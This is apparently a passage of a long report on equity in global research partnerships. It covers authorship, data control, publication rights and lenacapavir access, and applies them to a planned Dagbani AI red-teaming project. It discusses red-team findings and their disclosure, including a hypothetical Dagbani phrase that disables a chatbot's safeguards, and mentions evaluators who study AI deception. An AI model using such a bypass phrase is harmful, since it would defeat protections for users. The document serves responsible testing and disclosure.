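The first figure overstates how often local researchers are first authors in partnerships, because nearly a third of the articles had no authors from Europe, North America or another African country. Without those articles, the local share of first authors falls to about a third. It was 23% when the only outside collaborators came from leading American universities, and 65% when they all came from other African countries. However, collaborators from other African countries left local researchers out entirely in 23% of cases, at least as often as Americans or Europeans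 did.

Other researchers have misquoted these results. *Systematic review and bibliometric analysis of African anesthesia and critical care medicine* gives the local share of first authors for the whole collection as 23%, and describes it as encouraging that 55.1% of first authors in its own field worked in Africa. The nearest comparable figure is 52.9%, which is only slightly lower.

Trials show a similar pattern. *Global health collaborative research* cites a count of authorship in 1,593 articles on randomised trials from 1990 to 2013 for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria in low- and middle-income countries. Researchers from those countries were first authors of 49.8% of the articles. Their share was lowest in Africa and in research funded by high-income countries.

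The newest count, *Representation of Authors From Low- and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs) in Trials* (2025), by Marwah, Pearl and colleagues, covers 302 trials that recruited in these countries, found in samples from four leading medical journals in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. For each trial, the researchers calculated an index by dividing LMICs' share of the authors by their share of the recruiting countries. For example, if a trial recruits in Ghana, Kenya, Belgium and France, and five of its 20 authors work in Ghana or Kenya, the index is 0.5, because those two countries supply a quarter of the authors but make up half of the recruiting countries.

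The average index rose slightly, from 0.49 in 2008 to 0.53 in 2023, even though the average share of authors from low- and middle-income countries fell from 34% to 23%. The index could still rise because these countries' share of the recruiting countries also fell, from 62% to 41%. The index also ignores the number of participants. If Ghana and Kenya supplied 90% of the participants in the invented trial, an index of 0.5 would be too high. Marwah and her five colleagues all work for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published nearly half of the 302 trials, so their employer could do something about the problem.

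### What name order cannot show

All these counts are based on the addresses of authors' employers, which may not be in the authors' home countries. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues counted anyone with both an African and a European address as European, so a Kenyan at the KEMRI-Wellcome centre who also listed Oxford would not have counted as local. When they counted such authors as African instead, the overall pattern stayed the same.

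Name order is also weak evidence of who led a particular study. A first author in Ghana may be a doctoral student carrying out a Belgian professor's plan. ICMJE lets authors decide the order, and customs vary. On the consensus statement by Morton and colleagues, the last author works at Tanzania's National Institute of Medical Research. But the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine (LSTM), in its announcement, calls Angela Obasi of Liverpool, who is listed second to last, the "corresponding senior author". The two may have shared the role, but a count of last authors would credit only the one in Tanzania. Name order can be even weaker evidence in AI research, where some teams list authors alphabetically.

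Across thousands of articles, such exceptions are unlikely to explain why local researchers lose the first and last author positions so often when richer partners join. The counts are good evidence of unequal credit, but they do not show who chose the research question or controlled the budget. According to an essay in The Wire Science, discussions of authorship also neglect the "foreign gaze". A local first author may still be writing mainly for readers abroad, and the local health ministry may get little from the article.

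### A guaranteed chance to contribute

The most useful evidence on remedies comes from an HIV research consortium in southern Africa, led jointly by the universities of Cape Town and Bern. Clinics in six countries supply the data, and the consortium's rules give the people who supply it the opportunity to contribute to the articles. *Authorship inequalities in global health research* (Skrivankova, Hossmann and colleagues, 2023) examined 313 of the consortium's publications from 2007 to 2020.

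Of the 157 articles that analysed data from the region, 150 had an author from every country that supplied data, and the other seven had authors from some of those countries. By comparison, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues found that 48% of articles about Lesotho, one of the six countries, had no local author. The rule probably helped, but the shared leadership may have helped too, and there is no similar consortium without the rule to compare with.

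The rule did much less for leadership. Researchers in low- and lower-middle-income countries were first authors of only 14.6% of the regional articles and last authors of 3.8%. Most first and last authors were based in Switzerland or South Africa, an upper-middle-income country. More than 50 consortium members discussed the results and noted that colleagues in the poorer countries often have no academic post and no time for research. Without that time, doctors with full clinics every day benefit little from an invitation to draft an article.

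### Journals' remedies and the problem of token authors

The consensus statement began with the editors of *Anaesthesia*, who suspected that several articles they had received were helicopter research but had no agreed way to judge them. Morton and colleagues recommend that journals require and publish a reflexivity statement with each article, in which the authors describe how they made the partnership fair. They also want journals to expect local researchers to be first or last authors, jointly if necessary, and to drop limits on the number of authors. A reflexivity statement makes fairness harder to ignore, but the people who write it have a strong incentive to describe their partnership favourably.

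The Cape Town Statement, from the 2022 World Conference on Research Integrity, covers more than journals and treats unfair partnerships as a matter of research integrity, like errors or misconduct. The British Academy compares it with other guidance on research partnerships in a list of recommendations that includes fair authorship and fair payment of indirect costs.

There is little evidence that either statement has changed practice. LSTM endorsed the consensus statement, but seven of the 13 people who wrote it work there. The University of Michigan cites a study in which only 17.8% of global health journals had specific rules on local authorship. Marwah and colleagues' figures hardly changed, but three of the four years they sampled came before both statements. To find out whether reflexivity statements work, researchers would have to compare journals that require them with similar journals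 that do not, before and after the requirement took effect.

*Global health collaborative research* goes further and argues for mandatory local authorship. But a foreign team could satisfy that rule by adding the hospital's director as a guest author. The nurse would still get no credit, and readers might start to doubt local authors who had earned their place. The review of African anaesthesia research warns that gift authorship would undermine African researchers' contributions in this way.

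Its answer is to involve African researchers early enough to earn the first and last author positions. Members of the HIV consortium similarly favour joint first authorship and an inclusive reading of ICMJE's criteria, under which acquiring data can satisfy the first criterion and critical revision the second. This is a good reply because it gives researchers a right to do the work that earns authorship, instead of setting a quota of names. But it does not help researchers who lack the time, so someone also has to pay for that time.

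Shambe (2023), in *Bibliometric analysis of authorship patterns*, proposed instead that academics be judged on their part in representative collaborations rather than their place in the author list. That would reduce the competition for first authorship, but no single partnership can change how universities promote people.

### Three author lists from AI testing

AI testing has no comparable counts. Three documents on exercises described earlier show how differently organisers give credit.

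| Document | Named authors | Where local contributors appear |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on Google's Amplify pilot | 21 people, 12 of them based in Africa, and a group called "Data Authors" | Makerere staff and the country leads are among the authors; an appendix names about 90 data authors |
| Report on Singapore's 2024 challenge | No individuals; IMDA published it with Humane Intelligence | The acknowledgements name the nine partner institutes and more than 50 people who took part in person |
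| Paper on three public exercises, including Singapore's | 13 people, one at IMDA and none at the nine partner institutes | The acknowledgements mention participants and partners who chose to stay anonymous |

The Amplify paper gives local partners the most visible credit. The first author works at Google and the second at Makerere, and a note marks people from both institutions as equal contributors. Rashid and colleagues say that 155 experts co-authored the dataset, but do not explain why the appendix lists only about 90. Some experts may have preferred not to appear. "Data author" credits people for writing queries, whether or not they drafted or approved the paper. Under ICMJE's rules, those who did not would be contributors rather than authors.

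IMDA names the people who came to Singapore, grouped by country, but doesn't say which were testers and which were annotators. It does not name the 308 people who took part online. Medical journals advise getting written permission from everyone who is acknowledged, and if IMDA had followed that advice, it would have had to ask each online participant before naming them.

The third document is a short conference paper. Its list of 13 authors is mostly American, which is unsurprising because two of its three exercises were American. Four of the 13 had worked on the Singapore project. Kennedy and colleagues write that in Singapore's challenge "partner institutes developed a methodology", but do not name the institutes. Developing a method would meet ICMJE's first criterion, so under a medical journal's rules, the people who did it would have been entitled to an invitation to help draft the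 paper. The paper does not show whether they were invited, and some may be among those who chose anonymity.

The three documents show that the same work can be acknowledged by name in one publication and not mentioned in the next, but they are too few to show what is normal in AI testing. An academic in Hanoi would probably gain more from credit in the conference paper than in the government report, so an agreement about credit also has to cover every later publication.

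### A credit agreement for the Dagbani project

The agreement proposed here adapts clinical trial practice to AI testing. ICMJE recommends deciding who qualifies as an author while planning a study, and the HIV consortium assigns roles in the document that proposes each analysis. Likewise, the laboratory, the university and the testers would agree on their roles before anyone writes a prompt.

| Contribution | Credit |
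|---|---|
| Choosing the harms or designing the test | An invitation to draft, and a claim to the first or last place |
| Writing prompts and explaining why the answers are harmful | An invitation to draft |
| Recruiting testers, translating, or judging answers by a written guide | Name and task in the acknowledgements, and an invitation to draft if the person also shapes the test or the conclusions |
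| Raising money, lending computers or general supervision | An acknowledgement only |

Applying the third row takes some judgement. A translator who only translates finished prompts into Dagbani would get an acknowledgement. But if she points out that the guide's word for "threat" does not cover a polite letter to the chief, and the team changes the guide, she has helped to interpret the data and should get an invitation. The last row also applies to the laboratory's own managers.

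**The chance to draft.** Everyone invited would see an outline before the writing starts and the full draft at least three weeks before submission. They could comment aloud in Dagbani while a colleague takes notes. The laboratory would pay for their time, which comes to $720 for ten people working twelve hours each at $6 an hour. Anyone who does not reply would be dropped from that article's author list but stay in the acknowledgements.

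The consortium's experience suggests that this would put local people on the author list, but mostly in the middle. The laboratory should therefore also pay for one of the university's researchers to spend two or three months a year leading her own article from the project. If two people disagree about credit, someone outside both institutions should decide, because the university's testing centre depends on the laboratory's money.

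Before every publication, testers would confirm whether they want to be named or anonymous, because a subject that is safe today may be dangerous after an election. An anonymous tester could not be an author, since authors have to take public responsibility for the work. The university could still keep a confidential record of what she did.

Leaving out one tester's name may not protect her. If a paper on sexuality thanks 19 of the 20 testers in Tamale, anyone who knows the office can work out who is missing. For dangerous subjects, the paper should thank the whole team under a group name.

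A tester should still get credit for a prompt that is too dangerous to publish. The laboratory and the university would keep a shared register with the date of each confirmed weakness, the kind of harm and the people who found it. If two testers found the same weakness independently, both would get credit, so they would have less reason to hide their work from each other.

The laboratory would give the tester a signed letter within 60 days of confirming a weakness. The letter might state that she found three serious weaknesses in how a chatbot handled threats in Dagbani, without naming the model or quoting a prompt. Software companies already thank people by name for reporting security flaws, often keeping the details private until they have fixed the problem. The laboratory should also tell her when it has fixed the weakness. Rashid and colleagues hope that Amplify's data authors will eventually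 be able to see the effect of their contributions.

A promotion committee will probably value such a letter less than an article. The university should therefore decide before testing starts how much the letters will count, so that a lecturer knows what she would gain from a year of confidential work.

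## Control of data and the right to publish

A tester with a signed letter can prove that she found a weakness, but she can't decide who else learns of it. The laboratory might repair its chatbot within a week, or leave it unrepaired for two years while people in northern Ghana keep using it. The outcome depends on data control, the power to decide who holds, sees, reuses and publishes a study's data. Data control is separate from legal ownership and often more important.

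### One dataset, five kinds of right

In the invented rotavirus trial, several parties have rights over the same data on 4,000 infants.

| Right | What it means | Who has it in the rotavirus trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Legal title, as far as the law recognises one | The Belgian company, under its contract with the hospital |
| Custody | Physically keeping the data | The hospital keeps the original records and the key to the code numbers; the company keeps the coded data |
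| Access | Seeing the data | The company's monitors, the regulators and the ethics committees |
| Reuse | Asking a new question of old data | Whoever the company approves, within the limits of the parents' consent |
| Publication | Telling the public what the data show | The company and the investigators, on terms set by the contract |

The hospital has the only complete records but may need the company's permission to publish anything from them. The company owns the data but cannot identify the individual children. An agreement that specifies only who "owns" the data therefore leaves most practical questions open.

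### Genetic data from Africa

H3Africa (Human Heredity and Health in Africa) was the fullest attempt to settle these questions in advance. It was a group of genetic research projects that the NIH and Wellcome funded from 2012 to 2022. African researchers led the projects, and many of them had seen samples sent to richer laboratories, which could analyse them faster and publish first.

H3Africa's rules gave the researchers who collected the data a head start of nearly two years. They had time to clean and study the data before it went into a European archive. Outsiders could then apply to use it, but they could not publish their findings for another 12 months. An independent committee decided on the applications. The DNA samples stayed in storage centres in Uganda, Nigeria and South Africa.

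The head start probably helped. In 2020, a team led mostly from African institutions published an analysis of 426 people's genomes in *Nature* and reported more than three million previously undescribed genetic variants. But the project also paid for training and computers, and there was no similar project without a head start for comparison, so the effect of the head start alone is unknown.

Unclear terms of reuse can lead to disputes, as happened at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics centre near Cambridge. In October 2019 *Science* magazine reported that Stellenbosch University in South Africa had demanded that Sanger return DNA samples. Critics said that, without proper agreements with the African partners, Sanger had used African samples to design a genetic testing chip and had planned to have a company manufacture it. Sanger denied any wrongdoing and said that it had not profited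 from the chip. The argument was about whether permission to use the samples for research also covered a product, since nobody disputed that Sanger had received them legitimately.

Tiered consent is one way to make such limits explicit. A donor chooses whether researchers may use her sample for this study only, for other studies of the same disease, or for any health research, and decides separately whether companies may use it. The drawback is that someone has to record each donor's choices and follow them for as long as the sample exists. Testers could make similar choices about their prompts, for example by allowing their use in safety tests but not in training commercial models.

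The WorldWide Antimalarial Resistance Network, founded in 2009, pools data from malaria drug trials. It invites the researchers who contribute data to help with the joint analyses and to be authors, which gives them a real share in reuse and publication. An independent committee handles requests from outsiders. Custody of the data is less local, because the network is based in Oxford. Pooling has produced results that no single trial could. By combining 26 studies, the network found that the recommended dose of one malaria treatment was too low for small children, and WHO raised the dose in 2015.

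### When governments withhold data

A government can also use its control of samples to bargain. In early 2007 Indonesia, which then had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia, which was giving its samples away and might not be able to afford a vaccine made from them.

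Withholding the samples was dangerous, because WHO needed them to tell whether the virus was starting to spread between people. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic, so nobody found out how much harm the gap in surveillance could have done. But the tactic led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, under which manufacturers that use the flu network pay towards its work and promise to supply some of their vaccines in a pandemic.

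The framework covers only influenza. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is meant to extend the bargain to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The details are left to an annex on sharing pathogens, and countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex. The members set a deadline of May 2026 but were still divided at the start of that year, notably over whether everyone who downloads a pathogen's genetic sequence should have to register and accept a contract.

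The United States has been negotiating health aid agreements directly with African governments, and these agreements also cover data and samples. Kenya signed the first in December 2025, for up to $1.6 billion over five years. A week later, after a consumer group and others sued, the High Court suspended the parts that would transfer Kenyans' health data. The government maintained that the agreement protected patients' privacy.

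In February 2026, it became public that Zimbabwe had withdrawn from talks with the United States over $367 million. Its government objected that the United States wanted samples and data without guaranteeing Zimbabweans access to any vaccines or treatments that resulted. The American ambassador replied that the United States would start winding down its health aid.

These disputes involved states, so they apply to AI testing only by analogy. A university that refuses to hand over its prompts cannot put the same pressure on a laboratory that Indonesia put on WHO, because the laboratory can usually hire other Dagbani speakers. The university's position is closer to Zimbabwe's, where refusing meant losing the money. A small partner therefore needs its rights in writing before it depends on the income.

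### What trial contracts say about publishing

A typical trial contract lets the investigators publish but requires them to show the sponsor the manuscript first, often 30 to 60 days before submission. The sponsor can remove its confidential information and ask for a further delay to apply for a patent. In a trial with many sites, each hospital must usually also wait for the joint publication, so that nobody announces a misleading result from a small part of the data. These limits all have a reasonable purpose and a fixed end, whereas a clause that requires the sponsor's approval could block publication indefinitely.

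Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 protocols for industry trials that an ethics committee in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty restricted publication, and in 22 the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned the restrictions, so readers could not know that the sponsor had been able to block publication.

In a larger study from 2016, Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues collected 647 protocols approved between 2000 and 2003 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of those let the company review or reject manuscripts. The study counted these two powers together, although a right to review is much less of a threat than a right to reject. Nearly three-quarters of the agreements behind published trials were not mentioned in the articles.

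American medical schools were firmer about the right to publish than about sharing data. In Michelle Mello and colleagues' 2005 survey of 107 administrators, more than 85% said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish. But 41% would accept a ban on sharing the data with outsiders after the trial, and 34% would refuse it. These studies are old and cover only rich countries. Hospitals in poorer countries may have less power to refuse such terms, but the figures don't show whether they do.

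The best-known case arose in Toronto in the mid-1990s. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist, was testing the drug deferiprone for the company Apotex and came to believe that it was losing its effect in some patients. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, stopped the trials in 1996 and threatened to sue her if she spoke, citing a confidentiality clause she had signed. She told the patients anyway. Regulators later approved deferiprone for some patients, so the scientific question was less one-sided than it is often portrayed. But the patients in the trials were taking the drug and needed to know about the disagreement before it was resolved.

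### What an AI test produces

A red-teaming project produces five kinds of data, and each calls for different handling.

| Data | Main reason to share | Main reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Others can repeat the test on other models | Misuse, and leaks into training data |
| The model's answers | Readers can judge the harm for themselves | Some answers contain dangerous instructions |
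| Annotators' judgements | They show where local people disagree | Small groups of annotators may be identifiable |
| Tester details | Very little; a summary of ages and professions is enough | Arrest, harassment or loss of work |
| Unfixed weaknesses | People at risk can protect themselves | Attackers can use them before the repair |

There are three good arguments for secrecy. The first is misuse, which also worried Rashid and colleagues. They wanted researchers in poorer countries to have the Amplify data, but were still looking for ways to keep it from people who would use it to discriminate.

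Publication can also spoil a test. If a laboratory trains its next model on web pages that include the Dagbani prompts and good answers to them, the model may pass without having become safer. The remedy is to publish only some of the prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the partners might release 300 as examples and keep 700 for retesting. If a later model does far better on the 300 than on the 700, it was probably trained on the published ones.

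*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before findings are published. Software companies have long asked for the same. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then waits another 30 before publishing the details.

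People exposed to the weakness also have a claim to know about it. If a chatbot can be prompted to write persuasive letters accusing widows of witchcraft, a women's organisation in Tamale that knew this could warn chiefs to be suspicious of unusually polished letters. It would not need to know the prompt, and it could give the warning long before the laboratory had retrained the model. If the weakness is kept secret, the organisation cannot prepare, while anyone who has already found the prompt can keep using it.

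This claim is stronger for some weaknesses than for others. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Under the policy, a security vulnerability is clearly undesirable, would give malicious people real help in the near term, and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before telling the public. Most problems with what a model says or does count as behavioural flaws.

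By that standard, the letter to the chief is probably a behavioural flaw. It is cruel, but a villager could write one without a chatbot, and no simple patch will teach a model what seeing a cat at night means. A phrase in Dagbani that switches off the chatbot's safeguards on every subject, including weapons, would be a security vulnerability, and the university should keep it secret while the laboratory works on a fix.

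It also matters who controls when findings are published. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling software flaws that AI systems find. Under the plan, the people who maintain the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first, which makes sense because they have to repair it. In red teaming, the laboratory has to repair the chatbot, but it would also suffer most from the publicity, so it should not have sole control over the timing.

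The host government should not automatically receive everything. A ministry in Accra may have a good claim to know that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but a ministry in Kampala could use a file of prompts about gay men to find the testers who wrote them. The university can warn officials about a problem without giving them the prompts. If the officials themselves are the danger, it should warn a hospital or a civic group instead.

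### UbuntuGuard and the reuse of African queries

Once a dataset is public, its authors have little influence over what others build with it. In *UbuntuGuard*, researchers tested guardian models, which are AI systems that screen conversations for harmful content. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from queries by 155 African experts and confirm that these are the Amplify queries. They used only some of the English ones. (They also list South Africa among the pilot's countries, which Rashid and colleagues do not, although the totals of experts and queries are identical.)

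AI models wrote most of the rest. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into African languages.

The translations were uneven. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because its translation quality scores were close to zero. They kept 98 of the 388 test items in Igbo. Amplify already had expert-written queries in Igbo and four of the other languages, but the benchmark did not use them. In each of four languages, one volunteer native speaker checked 20 test items.

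The results are still useful. OpenAI's larger guardian model scored 95 out of 100 when the rules and conversations were in English, and 52 when both were in African languages. Even DeepSeek-3.1, the best model in the African languages, fell from 98 to 81. Translation errors may explain part of the gap, and all these models are now old. But Google's pilot did not report how models performed on its queries, so these results are evidence that reuse by others can add something the original team did not provide.

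It also shows how much reused data can differ from what the contributors made. A question about HIV that a nurse in Kampala wrote in English may now be part of a benchmark whose rules, dialogue and Luganda text were all machine-generated. She might be pleased, or she might think the rules are wrong for Uganda, but she has no obvious way to object once the data is public. Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge that the heavy use of synthetic text may introduce errors.

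The terms of reuse are less clear than the origin of the queries. The ethics statement in *UbuntuGuard* describes all the data as publicly available and taken from open-source repositories, but does not name a licence. Being able to download a file does not give someone permission to adapt it or sell products based on it. The purpose can also change, since Rashid and colleagues suggest using the Amplify data to train other AI models as well as for testing.

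### Licences for African language data

Creative Commons licences are the usual way to grant such permission. The most common open version, CC BY, lets anyone use and adapt the material, even commercially, if they credit the source. That suits a researcher in Ibadan with no budget, but it also lets the richest companies use the data for free. Two newer licences are meant to treat these users differently.

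| Licence | Who can use the data freely | What others owe |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Everyone | Credit |
| Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from legal scholars at the University of Pretoria and partners | Users in Africa and other developing countries, with credit | A negotiated benefit for the community, in money or another form |
| Esethu licence, written for a collection of isiXhosa speech | African organisations | Payment for commercial use, which funds more data collection |

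The newer licences apply benefit sharing to language data. They are too recent for anyone to know whether the payments arrive, and they would be hard to enforce. A community in South Africa can rarely tell whether a company abroad has trained a model on its recordings, and copyright may not protect a one-line prompt.

They could also backfire in safety testing, because a company that has to negotiate a fee before it checks its chatbot in Igbo may not check. A better licence for red-teaming data would let anyone use the prompts for free to find weaknesses, but require payment and a separate agreement for training commercial models. These uses overlap somewhat, because a laboratory that finds a weakness will want to train the model to correct it. The licence could allow that training and still forbid using the same prompts to build a translation product.

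### What leading evaluators get

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published terms for outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The terms suggest what a laboratory will accept when the evaluator has a strong reputation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish their risk assessments. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. Under the terms quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

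METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under this kind of access, shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. The evaluators explain that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the narrow categories announced in October. They could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

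A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the missing evidence. In a letter on 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to hand over the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, on terms that vary between them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full report goes to an independent safety committee of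 the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from talking to employees, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

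Many safety researchers consider OpenAI's terms too restrictive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

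Overseas partners have far fewer documented rights. The published accounts of Singapore's challenge and of Google's projects in Africa describe no right for partners to publish against the organiser's wishes, see a list of redactions or appeal to the company's board. Some partners may have such rights in private contracts. Partners in these exercises also needed them less, because the organisers meant to publish. A university testing an unreleased chatbot under a commercial contract would need them more.

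Overseas testers do not need everything that METR gets. They can judge a letter in Dagbani without reading the laboratory's internal messages or inspecting its training code. A university that sees fewer secrets should have more freedom to publish, because the laboratory has less reason to redact its findings. Anthropic withheld evidence that might help competitors build models faster, but it is hard to see how knowing that a chatbot misjudges accusations of witchcraft would help them do that.

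### A rule for the Dagbani project

The rule proposed here combines the fixed delay used in trial contracts with the right, found in the evaluators' terms, to describe redactions. Nobody has tested this combination.

**Custody.** The university and the laboratory would each keep a complete copy of the prompts, answers and judgements, so that neither could suppress an embarrassing result. The exceptions would be prompts about weapons and any that export law restricts, which would stay on the laboratory's system. Only the university would keep the testers' names, and it would store them separately from the prompts. Either side could use the data to test and repair models, but any other new use would need the other side's agreement and the testers' consent.

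**Disclosure in stages.** The public would learn of a weakness gradually.

| Time after the university reports a weakness | Who learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The laboratory | Everything except the testers' names |
| Within 14 days, if people may be in danger | The community board and one local body that the university chooses | What to watch for, without the prompt |
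| After 90 days, or sooner if the laboratory has fixed it | The public | The kind of harm, the language, how often the model failed and whether the laboratory has fixed it |
| After the repair and a successful retest | Researchers who apply | The prompts, apart from those kept for retesting |

The laboratory could delay the public summary for up to 90 days, and for another 30 if it showed someone outside both institutions that a repair was under way. After that, the university could publish the summary without permission. The laboratory could still require the university to leave out personal data, details of the model's design, and instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. It could not remove the finding itself, and the university could say what was missing and how much that mattered.

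Suppose the university reports the letter to the chief on 1 March. By 15 March the women's organisation knows that a chatbot may be writing accusations. The laboratory tries a filter in May, but the filter fails the retest, and the laboratory gets its extra 30 days. On 29 June the university publishes a page in Dagbani and English reporting that the chatbot wrote the letter in, say, 34 of 50 attempts and that the laboratory has not yet fixed the problem. The university keeps the prompt private.

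The 120-day deadline comes from software security and may suit language models less well. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model may take months and cause new faults. The deadline therefore applies only to the summary, which gives an attacker little help. Some laboratories may still avoid partners who can publish without permission, and testing in small languages would suffer if many did.

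For an unreleased model, the 90 days would instead begin on the day of release, because weaknesses in a model that only the laboratory's staff can use do not endanger anyone in Tamale. But the testers should first try the same prompt on the version the public already uses. If that version also writes the letter, the 90 days would begin at once.

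## Writing and enforcing the partnership agreement

Publishing a weakness alerts people in northern Ghana to it but does not fix it. Drug trials have a similar problem when they end, because participants may lose a treatment just as the results show that it works.

### What Gilead owed after the lenacapavir trials

The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial begins, for all participants to keep getting a treatment if they still need it and the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. The sponsor, the health system or the government can supply it. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and researchers must explain the arrangements to participants when asking for their consent.

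This duty covers only trial participants, not the rest of their community. When a study involves a particularly vulnerable group, the Declaration also states that the group should stand to benefit from the results, but it sets no price or date. The CIOMS guidelines go further and state that sponsors of trials in low-resource settings should make every effort to get a successful product, as soon as possible, to the population in which they tested it.

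Gilead treated its trial participants well. The two main trials of lenacapavir, the twice-yearly injection against HIV, took place in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand, Uganda and the United States. Baeten (2025), who works for Gilead, writes in *Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention* that the company offered the injection to everyone in both trials and would supply it until they could get it in their own countries. In South Africa and Uganda, Gilead made this promise early, while regulators were reviewing the first trial.

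The wider population had less access to lenacapavir in some of these countries. In October 2024 Gilead gave six manufacturers a royalty-free licence to make generic versions for 120 countries. The licence covers South Africa and Uganda but not Argentina, Brazil, Mexico or Peru. According to the *Brazil Lenacapavir Access Snapshot* (2026) by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the six manufacturers may not supply an excluded country even if no patent there prevents it.

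The exclusion matters because of the price difference. On 2 November 2026 the FDA tentatively approved the first generic lenacapavir, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's. Tentative approval means nobody can sell it in the United States while Gilead's patent lasts. Ungar (2026), in *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes*, reports an expected price of $40 a year, compared with Gilead's American list price of $28,218.

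Brazil's regulator approved Gilead's own version in January 2026, but the two sides could not agree on a price. Health Minister Alexandre Padilha said in July that Gilead wanted ten times what Indonesia and Thailand were paying (Health Policy Watch, *New HIV Frontier*, 2026). MSF reports that the government could pay about $400 a year per person. At that price, a budget that would protect 700 people with generics would protect 70. Brazil instead chose another company's injection, which people need every two months. *FDA, a "Anvisa" dos EUA, aprova genérico do lenacapavir* (Nascimento, 2026) noted that Brazil was still outside the deal when the generic won approval. That same week, *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien* (Prange de Oliveira, 2026) described an artist in São Paulo who had found a way round the problem by joining a study.

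In September Gilead and the Pan American Health Organization announced a way for 14 countries outside the licence to buy the drug together. Europa Press' *La OPS y Gilead acuerdan acelerar el acceso a lenacapavir* (2026) lists all four excluded trial hosts among the 14. The next day, the campaign Make Medicines Affordable objected in *A pathway is not access* (2026) that the announcement gave no price, quantities or delivery dates.

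Being included in the licence does not guarantee supply either. *An Innovation Withheld* (Matendawafa, Richards and colleagues, 2026) found lenacapavir in use in only eight to 12 African countries before the generic arrived. More than 125,000 Africans had started on the drug by November, according to *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026). But people also need lenacapavir tablets when they begin the injections, and *Lenacapavir* (Make Medicines Affordable, 2026) warns that a lack of tablets could undermine the generic rollout.

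Gilead seems to have met the Declaration's duty to trial participants, which weakens critics' claim that excluding the host countries from the licence violates the Declaration. The critics have a better case under CIOMS's broader rule, though Gilead can answer that Brazil is richer than Uganda and can fairly pay more. The dispute is over how much more, and Brazil had to argue about it after the trial, when Gilead no longer needed Brazilian volunteers.

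Merck started arranging access earlier, for a monthly pill whose main trial will not finish until the second half of 2027. By July 2026 it had licensed seven manufacturers for 129 countries and signed a memorandum with Fiocruz, the Brazilian government's biomedical agency, on access to the pill if it works. Merck and Fiocruz still have to negotiate the terms, including the price, but Brazil has a promise of talks while Merck still needs the trial.

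### Repair and retesting

Participants in a clinical trial may need continued access to the treatment after the trial ends. The equivalent for a tester's community in Tamale is a chatbot that no longer writes the letter to the chief. The laboratory should therefore owe the places that helped it a repair, and a retest in the languages in which testers found the weakness.

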